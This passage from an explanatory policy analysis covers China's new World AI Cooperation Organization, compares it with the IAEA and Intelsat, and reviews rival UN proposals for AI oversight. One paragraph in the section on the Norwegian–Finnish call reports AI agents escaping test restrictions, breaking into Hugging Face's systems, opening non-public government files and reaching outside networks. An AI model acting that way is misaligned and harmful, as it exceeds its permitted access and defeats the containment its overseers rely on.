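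The terms of access are just as vague. No announcement specifies which models or services WAICO will provide, at what price, or whether members will get anything unavailable to non-members. Xi made one concrete offer the day after the signing: 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also promised to work with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League and the African Union.

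Those offers came from China, and Xi addressed them to developing countries in general. If China continues to provide training and technology directly, WAICO could have little to distribute, as the IAEA did when the United States made its own deals on research reactors.

### Who has joined

The first 29 signatories included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* matches those figures. The other seven were Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela. The larger Asian and African signatories included Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa.

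Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By mid-November, 38 countries had signed, and China counted all of them as founding members, according to *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报).

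The countries known to have signed do not include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India or any member of the European Union. Apart from China, WAICO therefore lacks the countries that matter most in making advanced chips, so it could not run anything like Belfield's chip agreement.

China was the first signatory to ratify the agreement. Its legislature did so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, from the state news site Вести.ru, reported that the Russian government followed on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify Beijing. Клерк.ру gives 26 November as the date when the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree approving the agreement, so it is unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet. Intelsat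 needed two approvals to start, and the IAEA needed eighteen.

### How WAICO compares with the IAEA and Intelsat

| | IAEA | Intelsat | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that proposed it | United States, ahead of the Soviet Union and Britain in nuclear weapons | United States, with a monopoly on the rockets and satellites | China, one of two leading AI powers |
| First signatories | 70 states | 11 states | 29 states |
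| Main rival of that country | Joined the talks before the text was final | Stayed out | Has stayed out so far |
| Main benefit for members | Nuclear material and assistance | A say in the system, a return on capital and rights to inventions | Access to AI technology and training |
| Main condition | Inspection of assisted projects | Investment in the system | None announced |

China has less leverage over its partners in WAICO than the United States had over its partners in Intelsat. In 1964 only the United States could have supplied the West with a global satellite system. Today a country that dislikes WAICO's terms can buy access to American models, or download Chinese ones without joining.

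Computing power would be a stronger attraction than models, because data centres are expensive and nobody can copy them. At the Shanghai conference, China's Huawei showed a system that links many of its own chips to train large models, according to InfoCom. China could give countries a clear reason to belong to WAICO by letting members use such machines on favourable terms. But American export controls restrict China's own supply of advanced chips, so it may have few to spare.

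The Soviet Union probably joined the IAEA talks partly because other countries would have written the rules without it. WAICO puts little such pressure on the United States, because its announced functions would not restrict American companies or close any market to them. That could change if WAICO's members adopted technical standards that American systems did not meet.

Intersputnik, the small Soviet alternative to Intelsat, may be a closer parallel. But WAICO starts from a better position, because an AI model, unlike a telephone network, can be useful in one country even if its neighbours use a different one.

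Even if every WAICO member has one vote, China will have more influence than its vote alone would give it, because it hosts the organization, keeps the official record of approvals, and will probably supply much of the technology. The leading states in the IAEA and Intelsat also drew much of their power from what they supplied, so WAICO's voting rule, once widely known, will explain only part of how the organization works.

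### China's case and the case against

In a speech reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi called WAICO a response to the demands of the Global South (mainly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). According to the Economic Daily commentary, AI is advancing much faster than the rules for it, and developing countries have far too little say in making them. Xi also objected to governments stretching national security to cover AI in general, an apparent reference to American export controls.

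The American order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lifted two weeks before the Shanghai signing, supported part of this argument. Nobody can cut a country off in the same way from a Chinese model it has already downloaded. However, countries can download such models without joining WAICO.

The complaint about representation is convincing for frontier AI, where a few companies in two countries make most of the decisions, but less so for technical standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) already writes security standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. At the responsible group's June 2026 meeting, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that the World Bank serves, including 17 from sub-Saharan Africa, according to Biometric Update. WAICO would therefore compete with a UN agency in which developing countries are well represented.

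UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua. He added that governing AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies. His attendance and remarks gave WAICO some legitimacy but did not make it a UN body, and he has continued to press for a framework under the UN itself.

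Some doubt that WAICO will bring the world together. TNW cites analysts who describe it as an organisation for developing countries outside Western arrangements such as the European Union's AI Act. An Asian diplomat seemed doubtful too, telling Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". [Re]Group Playbook, a UN Foundation newsletter, warns more generally of a "new club order" in which rival blocs compete to control AI.

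The emphasis on access also raises a safety problem. WAICO intends to promote safe AI but also to support open-source development, which can include publishing model weights that cannot be withdrawn afterwards. If future open models have dangerous capabilities, WAICO could help to spread them, much as critics accused the IAEA of spreading the means to make bombs. At present this risk comes mainly from the companies that publish the weights, and they would continue to do so without WAICO. The organisation might reduce the risk if its members used it to agree on tests that a model must pass before release.

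### The Norwegian–Finnish call

Several incidents in 2026 made the danger of losing control of AI seem less remote. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health statistics site, and Anthropic reported that its own systems had reached outside networks during tests.

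On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* alongside the UN General Assembly. Biometric Update reports that 22 leaders signed it, including those of Canada, Australia, Germany, Singapore and the European Commission. [Re]Group Playbook says more than 30 countries support it.

The call asks developers to test their models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to check the results. It asks governments to agree on common standards and to tell one another about serious incidents. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

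Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. He seems to have had the IAEA's inspectors in mind, because the call includes no equivalent to the agency's supply of nuclear material and assistance. The call urges governments not to let the gap in access to AI's benefits widen, but the proposed institution has no announced role in closing that gap.

The IAEA's original bargain was assistance in return for inspection, and WAICO and the Norwegian–Finnish proposal each include only half of it. WAICO offers access to technology but has announced no inspection, while the Norwegian–Finnish institution would provide for verification but not supply technology. None of the countries that Biometric Update lists among the supporters of the Norwegian–Finnish call is known to have joined WAICO. If the two projects remain separate, neither can easily offer access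 to technology in return for accepting checks.

Developing countries have some reason to be wary of a body that only checks compliance. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. She told the podcaster Mark Leon Goldberg that some of these countries had resisted talk of AI safety because they suspected it was a way to deny them the technology, as they felt nuclear non-proliferation rules had been. India made a similar complaint about safeguards in 1956. Dwan sees growing agreement that governments need to discuss safety, but the suspicion could return if negotiations focused on restrictions.

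### Other proposals at the UN

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a different approach, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves most of the details to later agreements. Balakrishnan cited the ITU as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification. Biometric Update notes that these two jobs would require different institutions.

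He wanted to start with scientific cooperation, so that countries could compare safety test results and report incidents across borders. This resembles the early IAEA, which asked for little at first and left room for more. It would also avoid an immediate argument about inspecting data centres. But governments might stop at the general duties.

Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, supports Singapore's idea. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration asking the General Assembly to start negotiations. They argue that countries without large AI companies also need a say, because they already use AI in government services and essential infrastructure.

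Governments made several other proposals at the General Assembly. Turkey asked for a convention, Britain for a set of global principles and Austria for an agreement on autonomous weapons. These would require quite different treaties, so governments agree less than the number asking for action suggests.

### The American position

The US government opposes global governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. At a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, American representatives argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open models as a public good, according to TNW. In September Trump gathered leading technology executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, The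 Brussels Times reports.

The United States is more willing to deal with China directly. After Trump met Xi in September, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue between the two governments, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The United States also preferred to avoid the UN during the Intelsat talks.

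Direct talks have an advantage because the two governments have authority over most of the companies that build frontier models. They could agree to share warnings without first deciding who else should have a vote. But other countries would have no say in the terms, and neither government would have to offer them access. The talks could still lead to something broader. Dulles's private meetings with the Soviet ambassador in 1954 achieved little at the time, but both countries later helped to found the IAEA.

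### From Barbados to the next UN dialogue

In November 2026 Guterres spoke at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. He asked UN members to agree by the following year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with "independent, credible oversight", according to The Brussels Times. He also called for action on weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

A year is very little time to negotiate a new treaty, especially with so many competing proposals. A political declaration would be easier to finish, but it could not by itself give anyone the right to inspect a company. Guterres is also due to leave office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep pursuing the deadline.

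The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December. The meeting is meant to build political support before the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to every country, in May 2027. Supporters of Singapore's convention want the Assembly to pass a resolution opening formal negotiations. Neither the United States nor China could veto that resolution, but an institution with verification powers would also need access to the companies and data centres that those two governments control.
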